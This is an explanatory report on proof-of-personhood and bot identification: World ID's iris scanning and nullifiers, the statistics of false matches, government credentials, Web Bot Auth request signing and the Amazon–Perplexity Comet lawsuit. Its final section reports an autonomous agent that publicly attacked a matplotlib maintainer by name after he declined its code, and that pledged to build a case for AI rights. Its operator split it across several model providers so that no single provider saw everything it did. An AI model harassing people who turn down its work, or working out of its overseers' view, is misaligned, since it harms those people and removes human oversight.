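*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) sets two requirements for any such system. Adler and Hitzig worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded World, but the paper doesn't favour a particular design.

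The first requirement is that an issuer gives each person at most one credential. The issuer must check whether an applicant already has one. It must also either make credentials expire or periodically recheck their holders, so that stolen and sold credentials stop working.

The second is unlinkable pseudonymity. A holder appears under a different pseudonym on each service, and nobody can connect the pseudonyms, even if the issuer and the services pool their records. An anonymous forum could then ban a user permanently without learning their name, because the same credential would not open a second account. The forum could also allow more accounts per person, such as three.

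A state could issue these credentials to everyone with a tax number, and other issuers could rely on biometrics or on who knows whom. Adler and colleagues expect the credentials to resist AI because a model can't pass for a person offline and can't break the best cryptography. The cryptography will hold up only if designers keep replacing their methods as attacks improve. In September 2026, World introduced a new toolkit for its proofs, and its spokesperson told The Block (2026) that the best-known attacks, including quantum ones, should remain infeasible against it.

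Adler and colleagues also note that a credential's holder can verify an account and hand it to an AI agent, which might spread propaganda or run a dating scam. The credential only limits how many accounts the agent gets. It doesn't show whether someone is impersonating another person, since it contains no name, or stop websites from tracking people through their browsers. If a service lets one credential open any number of accounts, Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and pass them to bots.

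### From a scan to an anonymous code

World ID meets the first requirement with the Orb, a device about the size of a football. Tools for Humanity, the company behind World ID, launched it as Worldcoin and gave people who enrolled a cryptocurrency, WLD.

The Orb photographs a person's face and irises and checks that the person is real. It then converts each iris image into an iris code, a long string of bits that describes the iris's texture at many points. WorldDAO's *Biometrics*, a copy of part of World's white paper, explains that codes from two unrelated irises differ in about half their bits. Two scans of the same iris differ slightly because of blur and lighting, so the system treats two codes as a match if few enough bits differ.

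Next, the system compares the new code with the codes of everyone who enrolled earlier. Tools for Humanity at first ran this comparison on a server, according to WorldDAO's *Biometric Uniqueness Service*. World told the research firm Forrester that it now splits the work among three outside organisations (*Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*). In the simplest form of this technique, a device hides the number 7 by sending each organisation one of the numbers 23, 41 and −57, which add up to 7. Each number looks random, but the organisations can calculate with their numbers and combine only the result. The Orb then deletes its data, and an encrypted copy stays on the user's phone, according to Tools for Humanity.

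The credential doesn't contain the iris code. In the original design, the user's phone held a random secret. If the user passed the scan, World added a hash of that secret to a public list. A hash is a short value that is easy to calculate from some data but impractical to reverse.

To use the credential, the phone produced a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The proof showed that the phone held the secret behind one of the hashes on the list, but not which one. According to Worldcoin's developer documentation, the proof also showed whether the person had already performed a given action, and it could carry a message.

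The proof alone would let one person join a forum 60 times, since each proof would look like it came from an unknown member of the list. To prevent this, the phone also calculated a nullifier, a code specific to one user and one action:

nullifier = hash(secret, action)

Suppose Alice joins a forum and the formula gives the code 4821 (real codes are far longer). If she tries to join again, the formula gives the same code and the forum refuses her. Joining a dating app is a different action, so the formula gives a different code, perhaps 9073. Neither service can work out Alice's secret from its code, so they can't tell that the two accounts belong to the same person.

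This design had two weaknesses. Anyone who obtained Alice's secret could calculate her codes for every service and find all her accounts. And if she lost her phone and received a new secret, all her codes would change, so a forum that had banned her would treat her as a new user.

World ID 4.0, which World released in April 2026, replaces the single secret with a record in a public registry. One record can hold keys for several devices, and the user can replace lost keys and keep the same identity, according to Coinlive. A group of outside computers now helps generate the nullifiers. In the general version that Ethereum IPTF describes, each computer holds part of a secret key. The phone disguises its request, enough of the computers apply their parts of the key, and the phone removes the disguise to obtain the nullifier. The service keeps a list of used nullifiers and rejects repeats.

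Privacy then also depends on these computers. If they answered unlimited requests, someone could try every possible input until one produced a known code, and find out whose it was. Ethereum IPTF therefore recommends limiting requests with fees or proofs of eligibility. In World's published code, on docs.rs, the phone proves that its request is valid before contacting the computers.

### Why false matches increase with enrolment

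A uniqueness check can fail in two ways. In a false match, it mistakes a newcomer for someone already enrolled and turns them away. In a false non-match, it fails to recognise someone who has enrolled before and gives them a second credential.

False matches become more common as the system grows, because it must compare each newcomer with more people. If p is the chance that one comparison gives a false match, the i-th person to enrol has this chance of a wrongful refusal:

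1 − (1 − p)^(i − 1)

World's early, cautious estimate of p was one in a million for a single eye. If a match on either eye were enough to refuse someone, each comparison would have two chances to go wrong, so p would be about two in a million. After a million people had enrolled, the next person would have an 86% chance of being wrongly refused. If both eyes had to match, p would be one in a million squared, or one in a trillion, and that chance would fall to one in a million.

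WorldDAO gives single-eye error rates for two other systems. The table applies the same calculation to all three, assuming that errors in the two eyes are independent.

| Single-eye false match rate | Chance of refusal, either eye, 10 million enrolled | Both eyes, 10 million enrolled | Both eyes, 8 billion enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million (World's early estimate) | Nearly 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 125 |
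| 1 in 9 million (John Daugman's system) | 89% | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 million (NEC's system) | 18% | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1.25 million |

Total wrongful refusals grow even faster, roughly as p × N²/2 for N people. With World's early estimate and the two-eye rule, the system would wrongly refuse about 50 people while enrolling 10 million, and about 32 million while enrolling 8 billion. WorldDAO concludes that a system for billions of people must require a match on both eyes.

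The two-eye rule makes it easier to enrol twice, because the system misses a returning person if it fails to recognise even one of their eyes. World's early estimate of the single-eye false non-match rate was 0.5%, which becomes about 1% with both eyes. If 100 enrolled people each tried once more, one would probably succeed. At the setting WorldDAO gives for NEC's system, which has the fewest false matches, about nine would. This rate doesn't rise as more people enrol, because it depends only on whether the system matches a person to their own earlier scan.

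A stricter goal is to avoid any false match in the entire population. Daugman, in *Understanding Biometric Entropy and Iris Capacity*, compares this with the birthday problem, in which two people in a group of only 23 probably share a birthday. If p is the chance that two different people falsely match, a false match becomes more likely than not when the population reaches about √(1.386/p). For face recognition with an error rate of one in 1,000, that is 38 people. A platform therefore can't reliably use selfies to find every duplicate among millions of accounts.

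Irises contain far more random detail than faces. Daugman calculates that if a match requires at most 29% of the bits to differ in each eye, the chance that two different people match is about one in 10^20. Twelve billion people could then enrol before a false match became likely. The US standards institute NIST has tested his single-eye predictions in more than a trillion comparisons. At a 30% limit, Daugman predicted one false match in 1.1 billion comparisons, and NIST measured one in 2 billion.

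The amount of random detail in the iris varies between ethnic groups. Daugman's figures imply that, at the same matching threshold, a single-eye false match is about 58 times as likely in the group with the least detail as in the group with the most. A West African sample was near the low end. The risk is still tiny when both eyes must match, but a designer who tested only on Europeans would underestimate it.

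### World ID in late 2026

World had 1.7 million sign-ups in May 2023 and passed 10 million users by June 2025. Its product chief, Tiago Sada, said in 2026 that people had used World ID more than 450 million times, according to TechIntelPro, but this figure includes repeated uses by the same person. In October the app became available in more than 150 countries. Full proof of being human still requires a visit to an Orb (EconoTimes, *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*, 2026), so far fewer people can get a credential than can download the app.

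Zoom, DocuSign, Tinder, Okta and Shopify all announced new or expanded World ID integrations in April (Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026)). Axios also reported that World had struggled to get everyday internet users to sign up. Tinder first used World ID to check ages in Japan, where it cut the process from about half an hour to two minutes, according to Biometric Update. World also lets musicians reserve concert tickets for verified humans, which relies more directly on the limit of one credential per person.

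In October, World launched a set of products for banks and made its Zoom tool available to all of Zoom's business customers. No bank appeared as a customer, according to Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes Before Your Next*.

The Zoom tool compares frames from the video call with a live selfie and the face image from the Orb. If all three match, a badge appears on the participant's video. The tool addresses deepfakes, such as the fake colleagues on a 2024 video call who persuaded an employee of the engineering firm Arup to transfer $25.6 million. The badge lasts 24 hours by default. An employer can extend it to 30 days, but the longer duration makes it weaker evidence of who is on the call now.

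Two of the five launch partners for the Zoom tool have financial ties to World. Pantera Capital led a $52.5 million sale of WLD in July 2026, and the crypto arm of Bain Capital bought WLD both then and in a $135 million sale in May 2025. The buyers can't sell the July tokens for 12 months, according to *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* (Dina, 2026). Both firms may value the product, but they also gain if adoption raises the price of WLD, so their use of the product is weak evidence of wider demand.

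### Selling a credential and taking it back

In May 2023, people in China were buying World credentials for as little as $30, according to The Block's *Sam Altman’s Worldcoin rolls out fresh measures to combat black market* (2023). The sellers were in Cambodia and several African countries. World acknowledged "a few hundred instances" in which someone paid a person to enrol and had the credential delivered to another person's app. It changed the sign-up process and replaced fixed QR codes with changing ones.

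At $30 each, 60 credentials cost $1,800, more than the $1,000 the operator in the first section would pay to swing the vote. But a credential, like a SIM card, can be reused on other services, and if 100 services accept it, the cost falls to 30 cents per account. World ID is therefore better at stopping an operator from running 60 accounts on one forum than at stopping an operator with a few credentials from joining many forums.

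The 2023 price is also a poor guide to later prices, because WLD had not launched and the buyers wanted the free coins that people in China couldn't claim. An operator who wants forum accounts might value a credential differently. For a seller, $30 could be a lot of money. It is about 42 hours' pay at the 72 cents an hour that Ohlhaver and colleagues estimated for Indonesia.

World lets people reclaim a credential by visiting an Orb again, partly to discourage sales. Suppose a buyer wants a credential for two years and values it at $5 a month, or $120 in all. If the seller has a 20% chance of taking it back each month, the buyer can expect about five months of use, worth $25. The seller could then sell the credential again, which gives buyers another reason to distrust sellers.

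The right to reclaim a credential offers less protection against short-term use, because a buyer who needs it for a vote next week hardly cares whether the seller reclaims it in six months. The protection also depends on sellers living near an Orb and knowing they can reclaim their credential. Many of Idena's recruits seem not to have known they had anything to reclaim. World conceded in 2023 that its precautions didn't fully prevent collusion.

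A later feature, Face Auth, compares a live selfie with the face image from the Orb. If a service requires this check, a buyer would need the seller's face each time, or a convincing fake. A one-off sale then becomes a rental, with a new payment whenever the service repeats the check. Repeated checks also inconvenience honest users, so most services will probably reserve them for risky actions.

### Consent, payment and exclusion

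Most of World's early users lived in poorer countries, where a gift of its cryptocurrency, WLD, is a stronger incentive. Regulators have objected to these gifts and to World's handling of the data. In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered World's companies to delete the biometric data they had collected there, after finding that they had used WLD to induce people to consent. In October 2025, the Philippine privacy commission ordered World to stop because it considered the tokens "undue influence".

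Hong Kong's privacy commissioner found in 2024 that collecting face and iris images was "unnecessary and excessive". Biometric Update also lists Spain, Germany, Brazil, Portugal and South Korea among the places that had banned World or taken enforcement action by April 2026.

World replies that it has no central database it could read, that users keep their own images, and that outsiders can inspect its software. Sada told Fortune that people understand they don't have to give their photo to Altman or anyone else at World (Nusca, 2026, *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*). This is a reasonable answer to the fear that the company will look through people's iris images, but it doesn't address the Kenyan and Philippine findings, which concern whether people agreed freely. World could stop paying people to enrol, but it would then have to attract them with the services that accept the credential,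 and the operators of those services want to see many users first.

Even with encryption, people also can't replace their irises the way they can change a password. For this reason, INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, warns that even a breach of derived iris data would be serious.

If a popular service required World ID, it would shut out people who live far from an Orb, people in countries that have banned it, people whose eyes the Orb can't scan, and people who refuse to be scanned. Accepting other evidence would let these people in but, as with phone verification, would also give operators another way to get accounts.

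### Relying on the Orb

According to WorldDAO, World's white paper describes the Orb as the only component that users of an Orb-based credential have to trust. That still requires a lot of trust, because a corrupted Orb could invent iris codes for people who don't exist. The uniqueness check wouldn't catch these codes, since they would match nobody. An Orb that added 100 fake people a day would produce 3,000 credentials in a month, more cheaply than an operator could buy them from real people.

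Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, made a similar argument in his 2023 essay *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?* Even if World's software were perfect, he wrote, outsiders couldn't be sure that the hardware had no back door. Publishing the code helps experts find mistakes, but doesn't prove that a particular Orb is running it.

In 2023, hackers installed malware on several Orb operators' devices and gained access to a portal that displayed earnings and sign-ups (Gizmodo's *OpenAI Founder’s Worldcoin Reportedly Perpetuates Black Market for Iris Data*). The operators' logins didn't require a second factor. A spokesperson said that the hackers took no biometric or other sensitive data. They apparently didn't create credentials either, but the case shows that operators and their accounts may be easier to attack than the cryptography.

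World could reduce the risk by letting independent companies build Orbs and by inspecting devices at random. If it found a corrupted Orb, it would need to revoke the credentials from that device, and honest people who had enrolled on it would have to be scanned again.

### What one identity per person does to pseudonymity

A scheme that allows one account per person stops people from keeping a separate account for private matters, even if nobody learns their legal name.

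In *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* (2025), Buterin argues that one-per-person ID is a danger even when zero-knowledge proofs work perfectly. If most services allow each person only one account, people will in practice have to put everything they do on a service under a single identity. A government or employer could also force someone to reveal the secret behind their credential, which would expose all their accounts. World ID's original nullifiers made this possible because anyone with the secret could recalculate all of them.

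Adler and colleagues suggest that services could allow several unlinked accounts per credential. They also favour having several issuers, each of which gives a person one credential. People could then keep separate identities, and no single issuer could shut someone out of the internet. But the limit on fake accounts would be weaker. If a forum accepts five issuers and allows one account per credential, an operator needs 12 people instead of 60 to open 60 accounts.

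Buterin also prefers several issuers, none of them dominant. He suggests that, ideally, N identities should cost about N² as much as one. If one cost $1, two would cost $4, which a person who wanted a private second account could afford. Sixty would cost $3,600, more than an operator would gain by swinging a vote worth $1,000. This pricing is hard to enforce because 60 people could each get their first identity for $1 and sell it to the same operator.

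### Governments as issuers

Governments are an obvious alternative to World because they already keep registers of their citizens and have offices where staff can check documents. India has gone further than World with biometrics. Its national identity programme, Aadhaar, covers about 1.4 billion people, according to Daugman. It compared each new applicant with everyone already enrolled, because people could otherwise claim subsidies under several identities. But Aadhaar is meant to identify people to the state and other organisations, whereas a personhood credential should conceal who they are.

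Most national digital identities have the same limitation. Adler and colleagues note that Estonia's identity card uses strong cryptography but isn't meant to hide which cardholder performed an action. They consider a credential in British Columbia closer to what they have in mind, and cite the European Union's digital identity wallet as a related project.

A 2024 regulation requires every EU member state to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet is an app that stores official documents and lets people share selected facts from them, such as being over 18. But one adult can present the same proof of age for 60 accounts, so it doesn't show that each account belongs to a different person. To resist Sybil attacks, the wallet would also need to produce a different pseudonym for each service and reuse it whenever the holder returned to that service.

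If governments added this, they wouldn't need to pay people to enrol or build a new biometric database, as World did, and a citizen could challenge a wrongful refusal in court. But people without identity documents couldn't enrol, and people with two nationalities might get two credentials. A corrupt official could also register people who don't exist, as a compromised Orb could.

The largest risk is to privacy. Adler and colleagues warn that a government might force services to hand over their records. If it had also kept records linking each citizen to their pseudonyms, it could identify anonymous critics. A government that issues credentials must therefore be technically unable to make that link, because a later change in the law could override a promise not to look.

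A global forum would have a harder problem because it would have to decide which of about 200 governments to trust. A government that wanted to run a persona network could issue itself as many credentials as it liked. The forum could accept credentials from only certain countries, but everyone else would then need another issuer.

### What cryptographers can now prove

*A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) precisely defines what these schemes should achieve. It uses ideal functionalities, a standard method in cryptography. A designer imagines a perfectly honest referee who admits each person once and never reveals who is who, then proves that an attacker can gain nothing from the real system that it couldn't gain from the referee.

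The framework covers properties including resistance to Sybil attacks and unlinkability between services, and Choudhuri and colleagues also give efficient constructions that achieve them. Covering these properties together matters because parts of a scheme that are sound on their own can fail in combination. For example, a credential might hide its holder's name while its recovery process reveals it.

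The framework assumes that trusted authorities attest that each person is unique, so its proofs can't show that an Orb scanned a real eye or that an official checked a real passport. They also can't reveal a hidden puppeteer like those on Idena, because a rented credential produces valid proofs too.

Choudhuri and colleagues add a second type of credential, which people issue to one another to record real relationships and reputation. A service could then ask for evidence that a participant has a unique body and has dealings with other people. This would make a newly bought credential less useful, since it would come with no relationships. But a persuasive agent that controls one rented credential could start to build relationships, as it could in any other trust graph.

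## Signed bots and allowlists: Web Bot Auth

World ID and similar schemes try to limit how many accounts each human can open. But many website visitors are programs that don't pretend to be human, such as crawlers that copy pages for search engine indexes and AI agents that people send to shop or fill in forms. A site that wants some of these visitors can keep a bot allowlist, but it needs a way to check that a client using a listed name is really that bot.

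### Names, addresses and robots.txt

The oldest convention is robots.txt, a text file in which a site states which pages each named crawler may visit. Crawler developers choose whether to obey it. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) cites a large 2025 study which found that scrapers respect these files selectively. It also cites a 2025 post in which Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, accused the AI search company Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers to evade such rules. Newer proposals, such as *terms.txt* (2026) and *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026), would let sites set more detailed conditions, but sites would still have to recognise the bots that ignored them.

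Web requests normally carry a user-agent string, a line of text that names the browser or bot, but any client can copy another's. Cloudflare says that even honest agents often use Chrome's because they have no clear way to identify themselves as partly automated. Meunier and Major (2026) add in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that an agent may need to present itself as an ordinary browser for a page to display properly.

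Network addresses are harder to fake, so a bot's operator can publish the addresses it uses and sites can admit requests from them. But many bots run on rented cloud servers, where several companies may share an address and it may later be reassigned to another customer. An operator could buy its own block of addresses, but this is expensive, and the block may have a bad reputation from its previous owner. It could instead agree on a password with each site, but a crawler might have to do this with 10,000 sites.

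### How a bot signs a request

Web Bot Auth replaces these signs with a cryptographic signature. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures, a general standard for signing web requests published as RFC 9421 in 2024, and works as follows:

1. The bot's operator creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and publishes the public key in a directory, normally at a fixed location on a domain it controls.
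2. For each request, the bot assembles a short message, m. This contains the domain it is visiting, the address of its key directory, the times when the signature starts and expires, an identifier for the key, and a tag showing that the signature is for Web Bot Auth.
3. The bot signs m with the private key and sends the signature, a list of what it covers, and the directory's address along with the request.
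4. The site fetches the public key from the directory, unless it already has a recent copy, and checks the signature. A company that filters the site's traffic can do this for it.
5. If the signature is valid, the site applies its own policy for that directory address. It might admit the bot, limit its requests, charge it or block it.

In symbols:

signature = sign(private key, m)

check(public key, m, signature) = valid or invalid

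An impostor can copy a well-known company's directory address but can't produce a signature that matches the keys listed there. Because m includes the domain, a dishonest site also can't reuse a bot's signature to impersonate that bot on another site.

The basic signature doesn't cover the page's address or the content of the request, so anyone who intercepts it can reuse it on the same domain until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of at most 24 hours. Cloudflare suggests about a minute, according to Rijo (2026) in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*. A bot can limit reuse to one page by also signing that page's address.

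The site must record which directory supplied each key. Suppose an impostor publishes a key in its own directory and visits the site, which stores the key. The impostor then signs a second request with the same key but gives the address of a reputable company's directory. If the site looked up the key without checking which directory it came from, it would accept the signature and attribute the request to the company. The company couldn't detect this, because the site would never contact the company's directory.

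Stolen keys are another weakness. After the operator removes a stolen key from its directory, sites may still accept it until their stored copies expire, which takes up to a day in Meunier and Major's example. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, announced that each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but it did not name the algorithms.

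### The standard and its users in 2026

Cloudflare proposed Web Bot Auth in May 2025. That October, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, chartered a working group for it. According to *web-bot-auth*, a guide to the protocol, the group was due to submit its specifications for approval by 30 April 2026. It missed that date and adopted the protocol as a working-group draft only on 1 September. The draft is intended to become a standard, but it expires in March 2027 unless the group updates it.

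Companies began using the protocol before the IETF had finalized it. Rijo reports that OpenAI signs the ChatGPT agent's requests, and that Amazon signs browser traffic from Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running agents. Google signs only some of its agent's requests and calls this experimental. Cloudflare checks signatures across its network but requires operators to register their key directories before it treats their traffic as verified. Vercel, Shopify and Stytch also support the protocol. Visa and Mastercard have worked with Cloudflare to build payment schemes for agents on top of it.

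Meta joined more quietly. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Jérôme Segura of the bot-detection company DataDome noticed Meta had been signing some requests from its personal agent, Muse, and one of its crawlers since about 12 October. Segura described the number of signed requests as relatively small but gave no count or percentage.

According to Rijo's September explainer, 57.4% of web requests are automated, but that figure includes both signed and unsigned bots. Google advises sites to keep checking network addresses by default and to use signatures as a supplement. A site that refused every unsigned bot in late 2026 would therefore turn away some genuine Google and Meta traffic.

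### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with a key from a particular directory signed the message. It doesn't show who runs the bot, whether the bot is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request, as Meunier and Major acknowledge. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, compares this to knowing who is knocking without knowing whether to open the door. The signature also doesn't show that an AI model is involved, because a simple script can use an agent's credentials, as *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out.

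Web Bot Auth also doesn't identify the person an agent is acting for. Cloudflare has a category, signed agents, for agents that ordinary users direct. According to Cloudflare's *The age of agents*, the platform that hosts the agent signs the requests. If 10,000 customers use the same platform and one of them abuses a site, a site that relies on the signature alone can only block all of them or none.

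In November 2026, Cloudflare offered its customers a way to separate these users (Rijo, 2026, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*). A code called a Hashed User ID lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent. But the code stands for an account with the agent's provider, so an operator who opens 60 accounts there would presumably get 60 codes. The site then depends on the provider's Sybil defences.

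One operator can also have many signing identities, because each identity is only the address of a key directory. By default, every host name can have its own directory, and a domain owner can create any number of subdomains. If a domain costs $10 a year and the operator creates 1,000 subdomains, each identity costs one cent a year. This is another case of identity amortization. A site that limits each address separately would give the operator 1,000 allowances. The site could instead apply one limit to the whole domain, but if a hosting company gives each customer a subdomain, unrelated customers would then share that limit.

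### Agents that pass as their users

Meunier and Major designed Web Bot Auth for honest clients that want sites to recognise them. The operator of a persona network has no more reason to sign its requests than to register for Reddit's App label. Sites can't identify the network by its missing signatures, because people's browsers don't sign requests either.

Some agents act inside a person's browser, using an account the person has already logged into. Loosemore's *Know Your Agent* (2026) warns public bodies and businesses that a service may then see only an ordinary customer. Researchers are trying to identify such agents by their technical and behavioural traces, which is called fingerprinting, in papers such as *FP-Agent* (2026) and *Whose Agent Are You?* Segura says that DataDome still needs fingerprinting to catch the Meta requests that carry no signature. But a fingerprint can go out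 of date when the agent changes, and an operator who wants to hide can change the agent deliberately.

Even the maker of a legitimate agent may prefer not to declare it, since sites can use a reliable name to block the agent as easily as to admit it. A site could also show declared agents different content. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) found that content written only for agents is rare, although it cites a July report that *Time* had begun showing agents advertisements. Signing is therefore likely to spread fastest where sites treat signed agents better than unsigned ones.

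### Amazon's suit over the Comet browser

A US lawsuit has tested whether agents must declare themselves. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the site, according to the court opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026).

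Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not authorised to use the store. Perplexity declined to adopt a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

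On 9 March 2026 the district court granted a preliminary injunction (a temporary ban while the case continued). It found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission, even if users had allowed the assistant into their accounts (Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026)). The Ninth Circuit appeals court put the ban on hold before it took effect (Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026)). Perplexity argued that the district court's reading would let platforms use criminal law to block competing software that their users had chosen to install (PPC Land (2026)).

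The Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction on 4 August. The judges considered the assistant "a tool, not a person" (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). The user was therefore the one accessing Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claim against Perplexity. The judges were also concerned that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. On 10 September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to stop the assistant (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

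The ruling neither requires agents to declare themselves nor gives them a right to hide. It covers only access under the two hacking laws, on the facts then before the court. In a footnote, the judges wrote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

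The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, expects courts to examine what each provider does to help its users. A provider that helps enough could become the legally responsible party, but nobody yet knows how much help that would take. Meta's Muse could be harder to defend than Comet because Muse browses from cloud servers instead of the user's computer.

Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse agent on 20 September, partly because it did not identify itself while browsing. Meta started signing some of Muse's requests about three weeks later, though not necessarily because of the block. The episode shows that a site can sometimes detect and block an agent that neither identifies itself nor signs its requests.

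Contract law gives a site some power over a known company or a customer who values their account. It is much less useful against an operator with 60 fake accounts, because the site would first have to find the operator.

### When an allowlist resists Sybil attacks

An allowlist can make a Sybil attack harder only if the site refuses or slows down clients that aren't on the list, and each operator has to spend money or effort to get on it.

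Take a data service that only programs use, where an operator wants to make R requests a day. A listed bot may make A requests and costs L to list. An unlisted client may make B requests, and each new unlisted identity costs c. The operator will choose the cheaper option:

cost of the attack = the smaller of L × (R/A) and c × (R/B), with both fractions rounded up

Suppose the operator wants 10,000 requests a day, a listed bot may make 1,000, and an unlisted identity costs 10 cents.

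| Treatment of unlisted clients | Free listing | $5 per listing | $200 per listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Also allowed 1,000 requests a day | $0 | $1 | $1 |
| Allowed 10 requests a day | $0 | $50 | $100 |
| Refused | $0 | $50 | $2,000 |

A $200 listing fee gives almost no protection unless every listed operator has to pay it and unlisted clients get worse service. The $2,000 figure also assumes that an operator can't use one listing for several bots with separate allowances. A site can enforce that limit by giving each operator a single allowance for all its bots. To get ten allowances, the operator would then have to set up or borrow ten organisations, and the list's keeper would have to miss the connection between them. A credential that names a responsible person would make this riskier, but Web Bot Auth doesn't provide one.

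An allowlist is much harder to apply to a forum or shop, because human visitors aren't on it and the site can't refuse everyone unlisted. A bot operator can either declare its bots or open ordinary accounts, whichever is cheaper. A phone-verified account run by GPT-6 Luna costs about 79 cents a month at US prices for verification codes, and a $200 listing fee wouldn't affect an operator who opens ordinary accounts. An allowlist on such a site mainly helps honest bots avoid being mistaken for attackers, and the site still needs other defences against fake people.

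### Gatekeepers and the people they may shut out

Critics worry that a few infrastructure companies will decide which agents can use the web. Cloudflare employs an author of the draft standard, checks signatures for the sites it serves, and runs lists of verified bots and signed agents. In July 2025, it added signatures to its verification programme and, on the same day, launched a test of "pay per crawl", which lets sites charge crawlers for access. To charge a crawler, a site has to know whose it is, so Cloudflare has a commercial interest in bots identifying themselves.

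Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* supports the protocol but objects to Cloudflare's central list. To be listed, developers must apply, meet Cloudflare's policy and generate enough traffic, and Cloudflare removes bots that become inactive. The article calls this both quality control for paying customers and gatekeeping for the wider web. A student whose agent reads 20 pages a day might never qualify. A traffic minimum is also a poor defence against Sybil attacks, because a large operator can easily generate extra requests for each of its bots.

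Defenders of the protocol can reply that it is separate from Cloudflare's list. Anyone with a web address can publish a key, and any site can check it without a prior agreement. The IETF's companion draft *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) describes a shared format for lists of signing agents, so sites could use lists from several publishers. Signatures may also help agents that anti-abuse systems would otherwise block. An IETF meeting presentation on reCAPTCHA, a bot test, described agents as "guilty by association" with other automation and argued that they need special treatment to succeed.

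More than one list would reduce Cloudflare's power but create the same problem as accepting several issuers of personhood credentials. If a site accepts bots from any of five lists, an operator only needs to get onto the one with the weakest checks. In practice, many small sites will probably use whatever settings their traffic filter provides.

Meunier and Major say that their draft gives sites no grounds to treat unsigned requests differently. Treating them the same helps small developers and people who want to remain anonymous, but a site that does so can't meet the first condition for Sybil resistance. sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare — Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) summarises a Cloudflare argument that explains the conflict: a system for limiting requests can be decentralised, anonymous or accountable, but not all three. If anyone can create an anonymous identity without asking an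 authority, a client that reaches its limit can create another.

Assistive tools are a difficult case for signing. A blind person might use an agent on their own laptop to read pages aloud and fill in forms. If the agent signed with a key unique to that person, sites could use the key to track them, which is why Meunier and Major warn against tying keys to individuals. If the software's maker gave every copy the same private key, anyone could extract it and impersonate the tool. A cloud service could sign safely, but the user would have to send their browsing through another company.

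The simplest solution is to let such tools work unsigned through an ordinary browser. After the Comet ruling, their makers are less likely to face hacking claims for this, but a site's terms could still forbid it. Cloudflare argues that people should keep the same relationship with a site when they use an agent, and it has announced a coalition to develop standards for this. Rijo notes that Cloudflare hasn't named the members and that its proposal mainly concerns cloud-hosted agents.

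Loosemore also recommends limiting what any visitor can do, with or without a signature. A service could cap spending, ask the person to confirm unusual actions, send a receipt and allow mistakes to be undone. These limits protect a shop or a benefits office from a hijacked agent even if it doesn't detect the agent. They offer little protection for a vote, because an operator with 60 accounts needs only one permitted action from each.

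## Agents with no known operator: the matplotlib incident

A signed request can show which company hosts an agent, but anyone can run an agent on a rented server under an invented name. In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun published an attack on a matplotlib volunteer who had declined its code, and nobody could tell who was running it.

### A declined contribution

Matplotlib is a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Its volunteer maintainers had labelled a small speed improvement on GitHub a "Good first issue", meaning it would suit a newcomer. The agent submitted code for it, and the maintainer Scott Shambaugh closed the submission. The task was open only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*. The account's profile had a row of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji, which Willison (2026) recognised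 as a sign of OpenClaw, a program for running autonomous agents.

In a blog post of about 1,100 words on 11 February, the agent accused Shambaugh by name of gatekeeping and claimed he had "decided that AI agents aren’t welcome contributors", as quoted in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. A follow-up, *Two Hours of War* (MJ Rathbun, 2026), listed next steps, which were to watch whether Shambaugh responded, consider appealing to the other maintainers, and document future incidents "to build a case for AI contributor rights". The agent later published an apology but left the attack online.

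### What the operator disclosed

The operator left the agent running for six more days, then contacted Shambaugh anonymously. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reproduces the operator's statement, which describes the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts and switched between models from several providers, so no single provider could see everything it did.

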